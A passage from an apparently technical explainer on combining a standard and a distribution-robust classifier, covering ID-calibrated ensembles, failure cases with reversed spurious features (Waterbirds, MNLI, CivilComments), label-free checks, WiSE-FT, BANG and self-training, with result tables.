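| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3% | 45.1% | 50.6% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6% | 65.6% | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.1% | 36.6% | 46.8% | not tested |
| ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds and angles) | 54.2% | 50.5% | 54.9% | not tested |

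The two sets of results differ by at most 1.5 points wherever they overlap, even though the fine-tuned models differ a lot. On ImageNet-R, for example, the standard model of Kumar and colleagues scored 52.4%, against 65.6% here. The ensemble again beats both members on ID data. It also beats both on average on shifted data, with 60.2% against 58.4% for zero-shot CLIP.

The ensemble is 3.3 points less accurate than the zero-shot model on ImageNet-A. Calibration might have recovered little of this loss, because Lin and colleagues couldn't correct a fine-tuned CLIP's overconfidence on shifted data with a temperature fitted on in-distribution data. ImageNet-A isn't one of the eleven natural shifts, so the count of ten out of eleven may be somewhat too favorable.

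Zhu and colleagues conclude that ensembles don't solve the trade-off. Their conclusion is compatible with that of Kumar and colleagues because the two papers use different criteria. Kumar and colleagues ask whether the ensemble is at least as accurate as each of its members. Zhu and colleagues ask whether a single weight maximizes accuracy on both ID and shifted data, and none does. ID accuracy peaks at 82.2% with equal weights. Accuracy on shifted data peaks at 61.8% when the fine-tuned model has a weight of 0.3, but ID accuracy is then 78.6%. An equal-weight ensemble can thus improve on both models and still fall 1.6 points short of the best OOD accuracy.

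This experiment supports averaging a standard and a robust model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of calibrating them first. A limited search found no independent replication of that comparison from 2025 or 2026. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) fits a separate temperature to each ensemble member, but the members are similar networks, so there is much less reason to expect unequal miscalibration.

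## Shifts on which the method fails, and how to look for them

If a spurious feature comes to point to the wrong class, the theory predicts that the ensemble will be less accurate than the robust model alone. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three datasets that earlier researchers had arranged so that such a feature reverses:

- Waterbirds: the shifted data swap the water and land backgrounds.
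- MNLI: in the ID data, the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" go with pairs of sentences that contradict each other. In the shifted data they don't.
- CivilComments: comments that mention a Christian identity tend to be harmless in the ID data and toxic in the shifted data.

All three robust models come from group DRO. Shifted accuracy here means worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group of test examples where it does worst. Each group is one combination of label and spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups, including waterbirds in front of land. The worst group can differ between models.

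| Dataset | Test data | Standard | Robust | Plain ensemble | ID-calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ID | 88.3% | 93.2% | 90.1% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 60.4% | 88.1% | 66.9% | 81.1% |
| MNLI | ID | 82.9% | 81.5% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| MNLI | Worst group | 65.5% | 77.4% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| CivilComments | ID | 92.8% | 86.3% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 56.8% | 84.2% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

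On the worst groups, the calibrated ensemble is 4 to 12 points less accurate than the robust model. On Waterbirds, the robust model is also the more accurate one on ID data, so there is no trade-off to resolve.

### When to use the robust model alone

The ensemble averages 74.7% accuracy over all 14 shifted test sets, compared with 74.6% for the robust model and 64.3% for the standard one. This near-tie depends on the mix of datasets. The ensemble leads the robust model by 2.2 points on the eleven natural shifts and trails it by 7.9 on these three. Datasets with a reversed feature make up 21% of the total here, and the ensemble would fall behind if they made up more than about 22%.

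A developer who expects a reversal and cares most about shifted accuracy should therefore use the robust model alone. If ID accuracy matters too, the choice depends on how common the difficult inputs are. On CivilComments, the ensemble is 5.1 points more accurate than the robust model on ID data but 12.4 points less accurate on the worst group. As a rough estimate, the ensemble classifies more comments correctly overall if fewer than 29% of new comments belong to that group. But overall accuracy may be the wrong goal for a moderation system if most of its mistakes could be on comments about one religion.

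None of the three datasets meets the formal definition of anticorrelated features, which requires the standard model's top class to be the least likely one, so that the model can't do better than chance. On Waterbirds, chance is 50%, and the standard model is right 60.4% of the time even in its worst group, so it is at least that accurate on any mixture of the groups. Presumably it uses the bird as well as the background. These failures look more like the case where the standard model's evidence weakens much more than the robust model's. An ensemble can therefore lose several points of accuracy when a feature is reversed, even if the standard model as a whole still favours the right class.

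### Why calibration helped on Waterbirds and hurt on CivilComments

Calibration raised the ensemble's worst-group accuracy by 14.2 points on Waterbirds and lowered it by 4.2 points on CivilComments. The calibration errors that Kumar and colleagues report may explain the difference.

On Waterbirds, the robust model had an ID calibration error of 14.8% before scaling but misclassified only 6.8% of the examples. Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence could account for at most 6.8 points of that error, and the rest must have been underconfidence. The standard model was overconfident, so calibration moved the two models' confidence in opposite directions, as on DomainNet, and gave the robust model much more influence.

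On CivilComments, calibration raised the ensemble's ID accuracy by a point but lowered its worst-group accuracy. Both changes bring the ensemble's accuracy closer to the standard model's, so calibration apparently reduced the robust model's influence. That reduction is appropriate on ID data, where the standard model is 6.5 points more accurate. Calibrating on ID data gives each model an influence suited to that data, which can be too much or too little after a reversal.

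### Other failures and their signs

Reversed features aren't the only problem. These are the main failures and the signs a developer could look for without labels from the shifted data:

| Failure | Effect | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed spurious feature | The standard model pulls the ensemble towards the wrong class | Low accuracy in ID subgroups where the feature and the label don't match |
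| Shared error | Both models favour the same wrong class | The models make mistakes on the same ID examples |
| Changed class mix | The ensemble favours classes that have become rare | Both models' predicted class frequencies drift the same way |
| Confidently wrong standard model | The ensemble rejects a correct prediction by the robust model | The ensemble differs from the robust model more often than on ID data |

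Shared errors are the hardest to notice on shifted data, because the models agree. Checking how often both models are wrong on the same labelled ID examples gives some warning. Suppose the standard model is wrong on 10% of the examples in each class and the robust model on 12%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 1.2%. If both are wrong on 7%, they probably rely on some of the same evidence.

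Models trained in different ways can still make the same mistakes. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a search for harmful spurious features in an ImageNet classifier trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. The features found in that classifier also misled ordinary classifiers. Kumar and colleagues combined models with other kinds of robustness, but this result shows that a robust model and an ordinary one can share a spurious feature.

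### Average confidence is a poor warning

Comparing the two models' average confidence on the shifted inputs is an unreliable check, because the ensemble can work even when the robust model is the less confident one. In Africa, the robust land-cover model was less confident than the other model but more accurate, and the ensemble still matched the robust model's accuracy.

On Waterbirds, the same check is falsely reassuring. On the shifted data, the robust model's average confidence was 92.5% and the standard model's was 78.1%, but the ensemble was 7 points less accurate than the robust model.

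Average confidence does help in choosing which single model to prefer. After ID calibration, the model with the higher average confidence was also more accurate on 13 of the 14 shifted test sets, with land cover as the exception. But the size of the confidence gap is a poor guide to the size of the accuracy gap. On CivilComments, the average confidences were 80.1% and 80.4%, while the accuracies differed by 27 points.

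### Accuracy within ID subgroups

The most direct check for a reversal uses labelled ID data. The developer picks a feature that might be spurious, groups the held-out examples by that feature and by label, and measures the accuracy of both models and the ensemble in each group. In Waterbirds, the relevant groups are waterbirds in front of land and landbirds in front of water. If the ensemble is much less accurate than the robust model on these groups, it will also do worse on shifted data in which they are common.

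Waterbirds is an easy case for this check because its shifted data contain the same four kinds of picture as the ID data, in different proportions. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the dataset has a spurious correlation but no unseen test domain. Land cover is harder because no ID subgroup has an African climate. The hottest and driest locations outside Africa might be a partial substitute, but good accuracy there wouldn't guarantee good accuracy in more extreme climates.

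Accuracy is also hard to estimate on small groups. If 5% of 500 held-out examples have a mismatched background, the group has 25 examples, and an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 8 points. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 3,600 held-out examples in total.

The developer also has to think of the right feature to check. *Spurious Features Everywhere* reduces this problem with a method that proposes candidates with little human supervision. The paper confirms candidates by finding real images that contain the spurious feature but not the object. If a classifier still predicts the object's class on these images, it is relying on the feature. Neither this test nor the subgroup check can show whether the feature's correlation with the class will reverse after deployment.

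### Which model wins when the two disagree

The ensemble can do worse than the robust model only on inputs where their predictions differ, called overrides here. Measuring the share of shifted inputs that are overrides requires no labels, and the ensemble's accuracy can't fall below the robust model's by more than this share. If the ensemble overrides the robust model on 3% of the inputs, their accuracies can't differ by more than 3 percentage points, however the data have shifted.

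With two classes, exactly one of the two predictions is correct on each override. If overrides make up a share $\delta$ of the inputs and the ensemble is right on a fraction $p$ of them, then

$$\text{accuracy of ensemble} - \text{accuracy of robust model} = \delta\,(2p - 1)$$

Suppose the standard model overrides the robust one on 6% of the held-out ID data, and the ensemble is right on 70% of these overrides, for a gain of 2.4 points. On shifted data, the share of overrides rises to 15%. The increase is a reason for concern, but its effect could be anything from a 15-point gain to a 15-point loss, and we need labels to determine which.

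Labeling only overrides gives a useful estimate from few labels. If an expert labels 100 randomly chosen overrides and the ensemble is right on 40, the estimated effect is a loss of 3 points in accuracy, with a standard error of about 1.5. Labeling 100 inputs chosen at random from all the shifted data would give a standard error of almost 4 points, because the ensemble and the robust model would agree on most of them.

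How often the standard and robust models agree with each other is also informative. Suppose there are two classes, the models have accuracies $a$ and $b$ on each class, and their mistakes are independent given the label. They then agree on a share

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

of the inputs. With the ID accuracies from Waterbirds, this is 83%. With the worst-group accuracies, it is 58%, so a reversal like this one should cause a visible fall in agreement. If agreement drops below 50%, one of the models must be doing worse than chance.

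The developer can't tell from the fall in agreement which model has failed. Agreement would also be 58% if the standard model had kept its ID accuracy and the robust model's accuracy had dropped to 60%. The developer has to assume that the robust model is the reliable one.

### Drift in predicted class frequencies

A change in the class mix usually changes how often a model predicts each class. Suppose a model is right on 90% of A and 80% of B, and the two classes are equally common in the ID data. It then predicts A on 55% of the inputs. If it predicts A on 76% of the shifted inputs, and its accuracy on each class hasn't changed, the share of A must have risen to 80%:

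$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$$

The drift could also have another explanation, such as accuracy on B falling from 80% to 38% while the classes remain equally common. Comparing the standard and robust models helps to tell these cases apart. If both imply the same new class mix, a real change in the mix is more plausible. If one implies 80% and the other 55%, at least one model's error rates must have changed.

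Stable predicted class frequencies are weak evidence that accuracy has held up. If every background in Waterbirds were swapped between land and water, a model that relied on backgrounds would classify waterbirds as landbirds and landbirds as waterbirds. If the classes were equally common, these mistakes would cancel, so the predicted frequencies would stay the same while accuracy collapsed.

### Methods that predict performance without target labels

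Without shifted labels, a check can use only the shifted inputs and the models' outputs on them, and these can be the same whichever model is right. If the standard model predicts A and the robust model predicts B on a set of shifted inputs, the correct class could be A for all of them or B for all of them without any difference in the inputs, predictions or confidences. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this argument formally. Without some assumption that links the ID and shifted distributions, more unlabelled data give a better picture of the inputs but can't reveal how the labels behave. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) also notes that a term in standard guarantees for adapting to new data can't generally be estimated without test labels. Methods for predicting performance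 therefore have to rely on assumptions or on patterns that held in earlier datasets.

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, propose a score that uses only ID images. They run a model on pairs of images that share a meaning, such as two chest X-rays of the same patient or two pictures of the same ImageNet class, and on random pairs. With $D_{\text{same}}$ and $D_{\text{random}}$ for the average squared distance between the model's two outputs on each kind of pair, the score is

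$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{random}}}$$

A score near 1 means the model's output changes little between images with the same meaning. A low score suggests that irrelevant details affect the output.

For 44 chest X-ray models, the rank correlation (1 when two rankings are identical) between STAMP score and performance was between 0.84 and 0.86 on three of four external datasets and 0.31 on the fourth. Ranking the models by ordinary performance on labelled in-distribution data worked about as well, with an average correlation of 0.727 against 0.715 for STAMP. The evidence for STAMP is better on 27 ImageNet models, where the correlation was at least 0.905 on five kinds of shift. After adjusting for the models' ImageNet accuracy, it was still between 0.66 and 0.95, so the score provides some information there that in-distribution accuracy doesn't.

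STAMP has several limits for this purpose:

- It ranks models and doesn't estimate their accuracy, so it can't show how much an ensemble would lose.
- Its theory assumes that the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Mahbub and Biswas expect it to do worse when that probability changes.
- Very confident models can throw it off. Two models with extremely confident outputs ended up 20 places away from their true rank on one X-ray dataset.
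- It could miss a reversal like the one in Waterbirds. If nearly all the waterbirds in the ID data appear in front of water, a model that looks only at the background will give nearly the same output for all of them and get a high score.

Other methods use unlabelled shifted data. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), most of them rely only on the evaluated model's own outputs, such as its confidence or predicted frequencies, and become less reliable as the shift biases its predictions. The paper proposes using a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, for outside guidance. This should help when the foundation model handles the shifted data well, but it would add little if the robust model is already a foundation model, as with zero-shot CLIP.

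### Relearning the spurious feature from unlabelled data

A reversed feature still carries information. If backgrounds always pointed to the wrong bird, a model could do very well by reading them the other way round. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood and colleagues show how to learn this from unlabelled shifted data. They separate stable features from unstable ones, whose relation to the label changes. Their method keeps the stable model fixed and relearns the rest for each new source of data:

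1. Run the calibrated stable model on the unlabelled shifted data and use its probabilities as provisional labels, called pseudo-labels.
2. Train a new classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone. (With access to the stable features, it could simply copy the stable model.)
3. Correct the new classifier's probabilities for mistakes in the pseudo-labels.
4. Add the two classifiers' log odds and subtract the log odds of the class frequencies, as in the correction for unequal classes.

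For two classes, 0 and 1, let $q$ be the new classifier's probability that the pseudo-label is 1. Let $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ be the shares of true 0s and true 1s that get the right pseudo-label. Step 3 is then

$$P(y=1 \mid \text{unstable features}) = \frac{q + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}$$

Because the stable model is calibrated, its own probabilities are enough to estimate $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$.

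One of their synthetic datasets shows how this works. The stable feature matches the label 75% of the time everywhere. The unstable feature matches it 95% and 70% of the time in two training domains but only 10% of the time in the test domain. A pseudo-label drawn from the stable model's probabilities is right 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$). Among test inputs whose unstable feature indicates class 1, 40% get the pseudo-label 1. The corrected probability is

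$$\frac{0.4 + 0.625 - 1}{0.625 + 0.625 - 1} = 0.1$$

which is exactly how often the unstable feature is right. The combined model now treats it as strong evidence for the other class.

An ID-calibrated ensemble would fail here. If the two training domains are equally large, the unstable feature is right on 82.5% of the ID data and the stable feature on 75%. The ensemble would therefore follow the unstable feature whenever the two disagree, and be right on 10% of the test inputs. In the experiment, the standard model scored 9.9%, the stable model 74.7% and the adapted model 89.2%. The best possible score was about 90%. Training the standard model on its own pseudo-labels left it at 9.9%, so the pseudo-labels have to come from a model that is still accurate under the shift.

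The gains are smaller on real images. On PACS, a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adaptation added 2.1 to 2.9 points to the stable model's accuracy. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all methods performed about equally well.

Eastwood and colleagues' method has more requirements than an ID-calibrated ensemble. It uses several training domains to separate the two kinds of features, and it requires enough unlabelled data from each new domain. The stable model can be weak but must do better than chance, and a weak one makes the unlabelled data less useful. In the synthetic example, the unlabelled data are about a quarter as efficient as the same amount of labelled data.

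The two sets of features must also be independent given the label. A developer couldn't use the standard model's features as the unstable ones, because that model probably uses some stable features too.

Eastwood and colleagues consider the need for a stable and calibrated model perhaps the greatest practical challenge. The robust models of Kumar and colleagues would only roughly qualify, with calibration errors of 4% to 6% on shifted data from Waterbirds, MNLI and CivilComments. If the supposedly stable model also relies on a reversed feature, its pseudo-labels will be systematically wrong. The method would not detect this, because it estimates the accuracy of the pseudo-labels from that same model's probabilities.

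## Other ways to combine a standard and a robust model

A developer can use labelled ID data to fit the two temperatures, but could also use it to choose the ensemble's weights directly, by trying several combinations and keeping the most accurate one. Other options are to average the models' parameters instead of their outputs, or to train a third model with the help of the first two.

### Choosing the weight by ID accuracy

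A tuned ensemble gives the standard model a weight of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the robust model the rest. The developer measures the ID accuracy of all eleven versions and keeps the best. This is a form of stacking, which has done well in machine-learning competitions. Kumar and colleagues tested it on uncalibrated models, using the same held-out examples that they used to fit temperatures. These are the averages over all their datasets, 12 on the ID side and 14 on the shifted side. The figures for tuned ensembles follow from the per-dataset results, except for the 72.1%, which Kumar and colleagues report:

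| Ensemble | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.4% | 73.1% |
| Tuned, averaging probabilities | 90.1% | 71.8% |
| Tuned, averaging logits | 90.2% | 72.1% |
| ID-calibrated | 90.0% | 74.7% |

Tuning the ensemble weights works as well as calibration on ID data, but it gives lower accuracy than equal weights on shifted data. On the eleven natural shifts alone, the tuned ensemble that averages logits reaches 72.1%, about the same as the robust model by itself (72.3%).

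The result on each dataset depends largely on which model is more accurate on ID data. For ensembles that average probabilities:

| Shifted data | More accurate model on ID data | Tuned | ID-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | Standard, by 13.3 points | 64.0% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Standard, by 13.3 | 45.5% | 52.3% |
| CivilComments | Standard, by 6.5 | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Land cover | Standard, by 4.2 | 58.7% | 60.8% |
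| Cropland | Standard, by 0.2 | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| CelebA | Robust, by 4.1 | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Waterbirds | Robust, by 4.9 | 88.1% | 81.1% |
| DomainNet | Robust, by 5.3 | 86.9% | 86.1% |

Tuning matches or beats calibration only on CelebA, Waterbirds and DomainNet, which are also the only datasets where the robust model is clearly better on ID data. On the other eleven shifted datasets, the calibrated ensemble is ahead by 0.6 to 13.9 points.

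On Waterbirds, the tuned ensemble has the same accuracies as the robust model, 93.2% on ID data and 88.1% on the worst group. The search presumably gave the standard model no weight, which avoided the calibrated ensemble's 7-point loss. But tuning doesn't protect against reversed features in general. CivilComments also has a reversed feature, but the standard model is better on ID data there, so the tuned ensemble's accuracy is close to the standard model's 56.8%.

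On Cropland, the two models are almost equally accurate on ID data, so small differences between training runs can decide the weight. The tuned ensemble's accuracy in Indiana and Kentucky has a reported error of 5.5 points, compared with 5.8 for the standard model and 0.8 for the calibrated ensemble.

### Why ID accuracy says little about the right weight

On ImageNet, the tuned ensemble is 82.3% accurate and the plain one 82.1%. That 0.2-point difference would be one example in a held-out set of 500. On ImageNet-R, the tuned ensemble is 64.0% accurate and the plain one 77.5%. The search therefore used a very small difference in held-out accuracy to select an ensemble that is 13.5 points less accurate under shift.

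The CLIP experiment by Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, shows the same thing for a range of weights. Going from equal weights to the fine-tuned model alone lowers ID accuracy by only 0.9 points, from 82.2% to 81.3%, but lowers average accuracy on shifted data by 6.5 points, from 60.2% to 53.7%.

ID accuracy has to be fairly flat near its peak. A small change in the weight alters predictions only on inputs where the ensemble is close to a tie, and at the best weight, about as many of these predictions become right as become wrong. Accuracy on shifted data usually peaks at a different weight, so the gains and losses on that data don't cancel. Suppose that in a two-class task, changing the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 alters the ensemble's prediction on 1% of ID inputs, and half of the new predictions are right. ID accuracy stays the same. If the same change alters 4% of predictions on shifted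 data and only a quarter of the new ones are right, accuracy on that data falls by 2 points.

Training settings present the same difficulty. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with two learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the parameters. The resulting models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under shift.

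Calibration instead uses the labels to compare each model's confidence with that model's own accuracy, without comparing accuracy between models. When an ensemble adds logits, the two temperatures act as a weight, as shown earlier. If the models were fully calibrated and independent given the label, that weight would also be the best one for ID data, and a search with unlimited data would find it too. Real models don't meet these conditions. On ImageNet, the tuned ensemble that averages logits is 0.7 points more accurate than the calibrated one that adds them, but it is 9 points less accurate on ImageNet-R (64.7% against 73.7%). No theorem guarantees that the calibrated weight will suit shifted data better, so the case for it is that it did so on most of these datasets.

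### Averaging parameters instead of outputs

Wortsman and colleagues combine the models before running them. Their method is called WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It starts with a model that can already classify without training on the task, such as zero-shot CLIP, and a fine-tuned copy of that model. If $\theta_0$ is the list of all the original model's parameters, $\theta_1$ is the list after fine-tuning and $f(x,\theta)$ is the network's output for input $x$, the combined model is

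$$f\bigl(x,\ (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1\bigr)$$

A standard and a robust model can also be combined into a single network by taking a weighted average of each parameter, with a mixing weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The combined network takes no more compute to run than either original, whereas averaging outputs requires running both models.

Wortsman and colleagues report these accuracies for a large version of CLIP. The shifted column averages ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A:

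| Model | ImageNet (ID) | Five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned, all layers | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT, all layers, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| Fine-tuned, last layer only | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| WiSE-FT, last layer only, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 83.7% | 75.9% |

With all layers, the averaged model beats both of its members on both kinds of data. Averaging also helps when the zero-shot model is poor. Zero-shot CLIP scores below 30% on satellite images and wildlife photographs from new places, yet averaging it with the fine-tuned model improves on the fine-tuned model alone by 3.5 and 6.2 points under shift.

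The method requires both networks to have the same architecture and to share part of their training. Networks aren't linear in their parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a useless one. If the two started from different random parameters, the average is no better than an untrained network. Fine-tuning apparently keeps the parameters close enough to their starting point for averaging to work, although Wortsman and colleagues leave the full explanation open.

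This rules out several pairs in the earlier experiments. For example, the standard land-cover model takes climate data as an input and the robust one doesn't, so their parameters don't correspond. An ID-calibrated ensemble needs only the two models' outputs, so it can combine networks of any design.

### Choosing the mixing weight

Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when the developer knows nothing about the shift. In their results, the best single mixing weight for ImageNet reaches 87.1% and the best for the five shifts reaches 77.4%, only 0.3 and 0.5 points above the results at 0.5. But 0.5 isn't always the obvious choice. For another large image model, a mixing weight of 0.8 improved accuracy under shift by 2.2 points over the fine-tuned model and kept ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model's.

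Kumar and colleagues object that learning how to combine the two models may require labelled shifted data. Fixing the mixing weight at 0.5 avoids this, but some later researchers chose the weight by ID accuracy. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) does so for CLIP on a medical dataset, with 0, 0.5 and 1 as the candidates. Choosing the weight this way has the same weakness as tuning an ensemble, because weights of 0 and 1 each discard one of the models, and ID accuracy may barely distinguish them from 0.5.

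### When the two kinds of averaging coincide

If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging parameters is the same as averaging logits. Both models then compute the same features $g(x)$ and multiply them by different matrices, $W_0$ and $W_1$, so

$$g(x)^{\top}\bigl[(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\bigr] = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^{\top}W_0 + \alpha\,g(x)^{\top}W_1$$

In this special case, a calibrated ensemble that adds logits also needs only one pass. The developer can fit the temperatures as usual and build one network whose last layer is $W_0/T_0 + W_1/T_1$. This doesn't work for averaged probabilities, because the softmax is applied before averaging.

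When fine-tuning changes every layer, averaging parameters and ensembling outputs give different predictions, and averaging parameters seems to do better under shift. The closest comparison comes from two separate papers. Lin and colleagues list results for WiSE-FT, which averages parameters, on the same size of CLIP that Zhu and colleagues used, with members of almost the same accuracy. WiSE-FT scores 81.7% on ImageNet and 63.0% on the five shifts, while the plain ensemble of outputs scores 82.2% and 60.2%. Parameter averaging is almost 3 points better on shifted data and half a point worse on ID data, and it uses half the compute.

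Lin and colleagues explain the advantage with the simple two-layer networks they use in their theory. The first layer selects features and the second assigns them to classes. Adding the outputs of two such networks makes a shared feature count twice as much as a feature that only one network uses. Adding their parameters doubles the shared feature in both layers, so it counts four times as much. This extra emphasis helps if the networks share mostly dependable features and differ in their spurious ones.

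Averaging parameters can also be slightly less accurate than averaging outputs. This happens in one of Lin and colleagues' worked cases, where each network uses two dependable and three spurious features and the two networks share one of each kind. Lin and colleagues say that greater overlap in dependable features is a conjecture. To test it indirectly, they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and compared both methods on recognising places, cars, textures and food, where ImageNet training should have taught the model few relevant features. Parameter averaging had no advantage on those tasks, which they take as support.

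### How an average can be right when both models are wrong

Lin and colleagues found many shifted images that WiSE-FT classifies correctly although both of the two models it averages get them wrong. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, these images make up a larger share of the dataset than WiSE-FT's gain in accuracy over the better of the two models, so WiSE-FT does worse than that model on the remaining images.

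The earlier example of a brown dog on grass showed how this can happen on one input. A calculation shows how much difference it can make. Suppose there are three classes, and a model uses two dependable features and three spurious ones. Each feature adds 1 to the logit of the class it points to. Under a strong shift, each spurious feature takes a random value 90% of the time, so it points to any particular wrong class with probability 0.3. That class beats the true one only if all three spurious features point to it, which has a probability of

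$$0.3^3 = 2.7\%$$

Now add the logits of a second model that uses two other dependable features and three other spurious ones. The true class has at least 4 points, so a wrong class needs at least 5 of the 6 spurious features to win. It wins if all six point to it, or if five do and the sixth points to the other wrong class:

$$0.3^6 + 6 \times 0.3^5 \times 0.3 = 0.5\%$$

If the sixth feature points to the true class, the result is a tie.

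### An overconfident model and balanced averaging

The calculation gives both models logits of the same size. Lin and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model has too much influence in WiSE-FT because it is overconfident on shifted data. On inputs that the zero-shot model gets right and the fine-tuned model gets wrong, they found that the fine-tuned model typically favored its wrong answer more strongly than the zero-shot model favored the right one.

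The severity of this problem may depend on how much of the network fine-tuning changes. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only the last layer, the fine-tuned classifier had a larger average gap between its top two logits than the zero-shot model on ImageNet and a smaller one under shift, which is the pattern an ensemble needs. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned all the layers.

A temperature fitted on ID data leaves the fine-tuned model overconfident under shift. WiSE-FT also averages the weights of all layers, while a temperature rescales only the final logits, so it can't correct an imbalance in the earlier layers.

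Lin and colleagues respond with balanced averaging, or BANG, which prevents overconfidence during fine-tuning and then averages the parameters as before. It uses one or both of two standard techniques:

- Label smoothing lowers the training target for the true class from 1 to, say, 0.9 and spreads the remainder over the other classes. The model then has no reason to push its confidence towards 1.
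- Mixup creates new training examples by blending two images and blending their labels in the same proportion.

| Model | ImageNet (ID) | Five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned in the ordinary way | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned with both techniques | 82.9% | 56.6% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| BANG, label smoothing | 82.1% | 63.9% |
| BANG, Mixup | 81.5% | 64.7% |
| BANG, both | 81.6% | 64.9% |

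BANG with both techniques is 1.9 points more accurate than ordinary WiSE-FT under shift. On ID data, though, it is 1.3 points less accurate than its own fine-tuned member, so unlike ordinary WiSE-FT, it doesn't match both of its members on both kinds of data.

### How much of the gain comes from better calibration

The two techniques also raise the fine-tuned model's own accuracy under shift by 2.8 points, which could explain BANG's gain even if calibration contributed nothing. Lin and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by leaving the ordinary fine-tuned model unchanged and reducing its share of the average. In one experiment, they reduced its share only in the last layer, which is the nearest equivalent to a temperature. In another, they reduced it in every layer.

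| Version | Five shifts |
|---|---|
| WiSE-FT with equal shares | 63.0% |
| Smaller share in the last layer only | 63.0% |
| Smaller share in every layer | 64.1% |
| BANG | 64.9% |

They conclude that WiSE-FT benefits significantly from better calibration, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. For each shifted dataset, they tried shares of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for the fine-tuned model and kept the best one, which requires labels from that dataset. Since 0.5 was among the options, the result could hardly be worse than ordinary WiSE-FT. Changing the share in every layer is also the same as choosing a different $\alpha$. The 1.1-point gain therefore shows that the fine-tuned model has too much influence under shift at $\alpha = 0.5$ and that a developer with labels from the shifted dataset could correct this, but not that a correction fitted on ID data would work.

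A control by Lin and colleagues better supports the role of confidence. They fine-tuned CLIP with flipped, rotated or recoloured images, which doesn't reduce overconfidence. Averaging each of these models with the zero-shot one gave 63.1%, 63.1% and 63.4%, barely better than ordinary WiSE-FT. The comparison still isn't perfect, because these changes also improved the fine-tuned model itself less than Mixup did.

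### Self-training on unlabelled data

In self-training, one model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs and another model learns from those labels. Xie and colleagues' method, In-N-Out, uses this to combine the strengths of the standard and robust models. The standard model labels extra ID inputs, because it is more accurate on them, and the pretrained robust model then trains on these labelled inputs. The result is a single model that doesn't need the spurious inputs.

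Kumar and colleagues compared this with their ensemble on the three datasets that Xie and colleagues had used in common with them. Reported errors are in brackets:

| Test data | Self-training | ID-calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Cropland, ID | 95.3% (0.2) | 95.6% (0.1) |
| Cropland, shifted | 90.6% (0.6) | 91.3% (0.8) |
| Land cover, ID | 77.0% (0.4) | 77.2% (0.2) |
| Land cover, shifted | 61.0% (0.7) | 60.8% (0.8) |
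| CelebA, ID | 93.1% (0.2) | 94.5% (0.5) |
| CelebA, shifted | 78.7% (0.7) | 77.6% (1.2) |

They say that the ensemble matches or outperforms self-training on all three datasets, both ID and OOD. This is true only if a shortfall within the reported errors counts as a match, because the ensemble is 0.2 points behind on shifted land cover and 1.1 behind on shifted CelebA. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that the ensemble outperforms self-training both ID and OOD. It does so on ID data, by 0.6 points on average, but on shifted data it averages 76.6%, compared with 76.8% for self-training.

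The ensemble is about as accurate as In-N-Out without the self-training step, so it needs less training. But both methods start from the same robust models, which had already learned from unlabelled shifted inputs. Kumar and colleagues also left out a stronger version of In-N-Out that repeats the self-training on unlabelled shifted data, saying that their setting doesn't allow it. A developer who has such data could use that version, or could start the self-training with labels from the ensemble.

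Self-training has the advantage of producing a single model. Kumar and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains one model to imitate the ensemble's outputs, might also reduce their method to a single model, but they didn't test it. Wortsman and colleagues found that output ensembles mostly outperformed distilled models on image classification, so distillation might lose some of the ensemble's accuracy.

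### What each method needs and costs

For two trained models with different designs, the realistic choices are a plain, tuned or ID-calibrated ensemble. Of these, the calibrated ensemble has performed best under shift. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, WiSE-FT is a strong alternative because it takes half as much compute to run as an ensemble. BANG and self-training require access to the training process.

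| Method | Needs besides the two models | Further training | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | Nothing | None | 2 |
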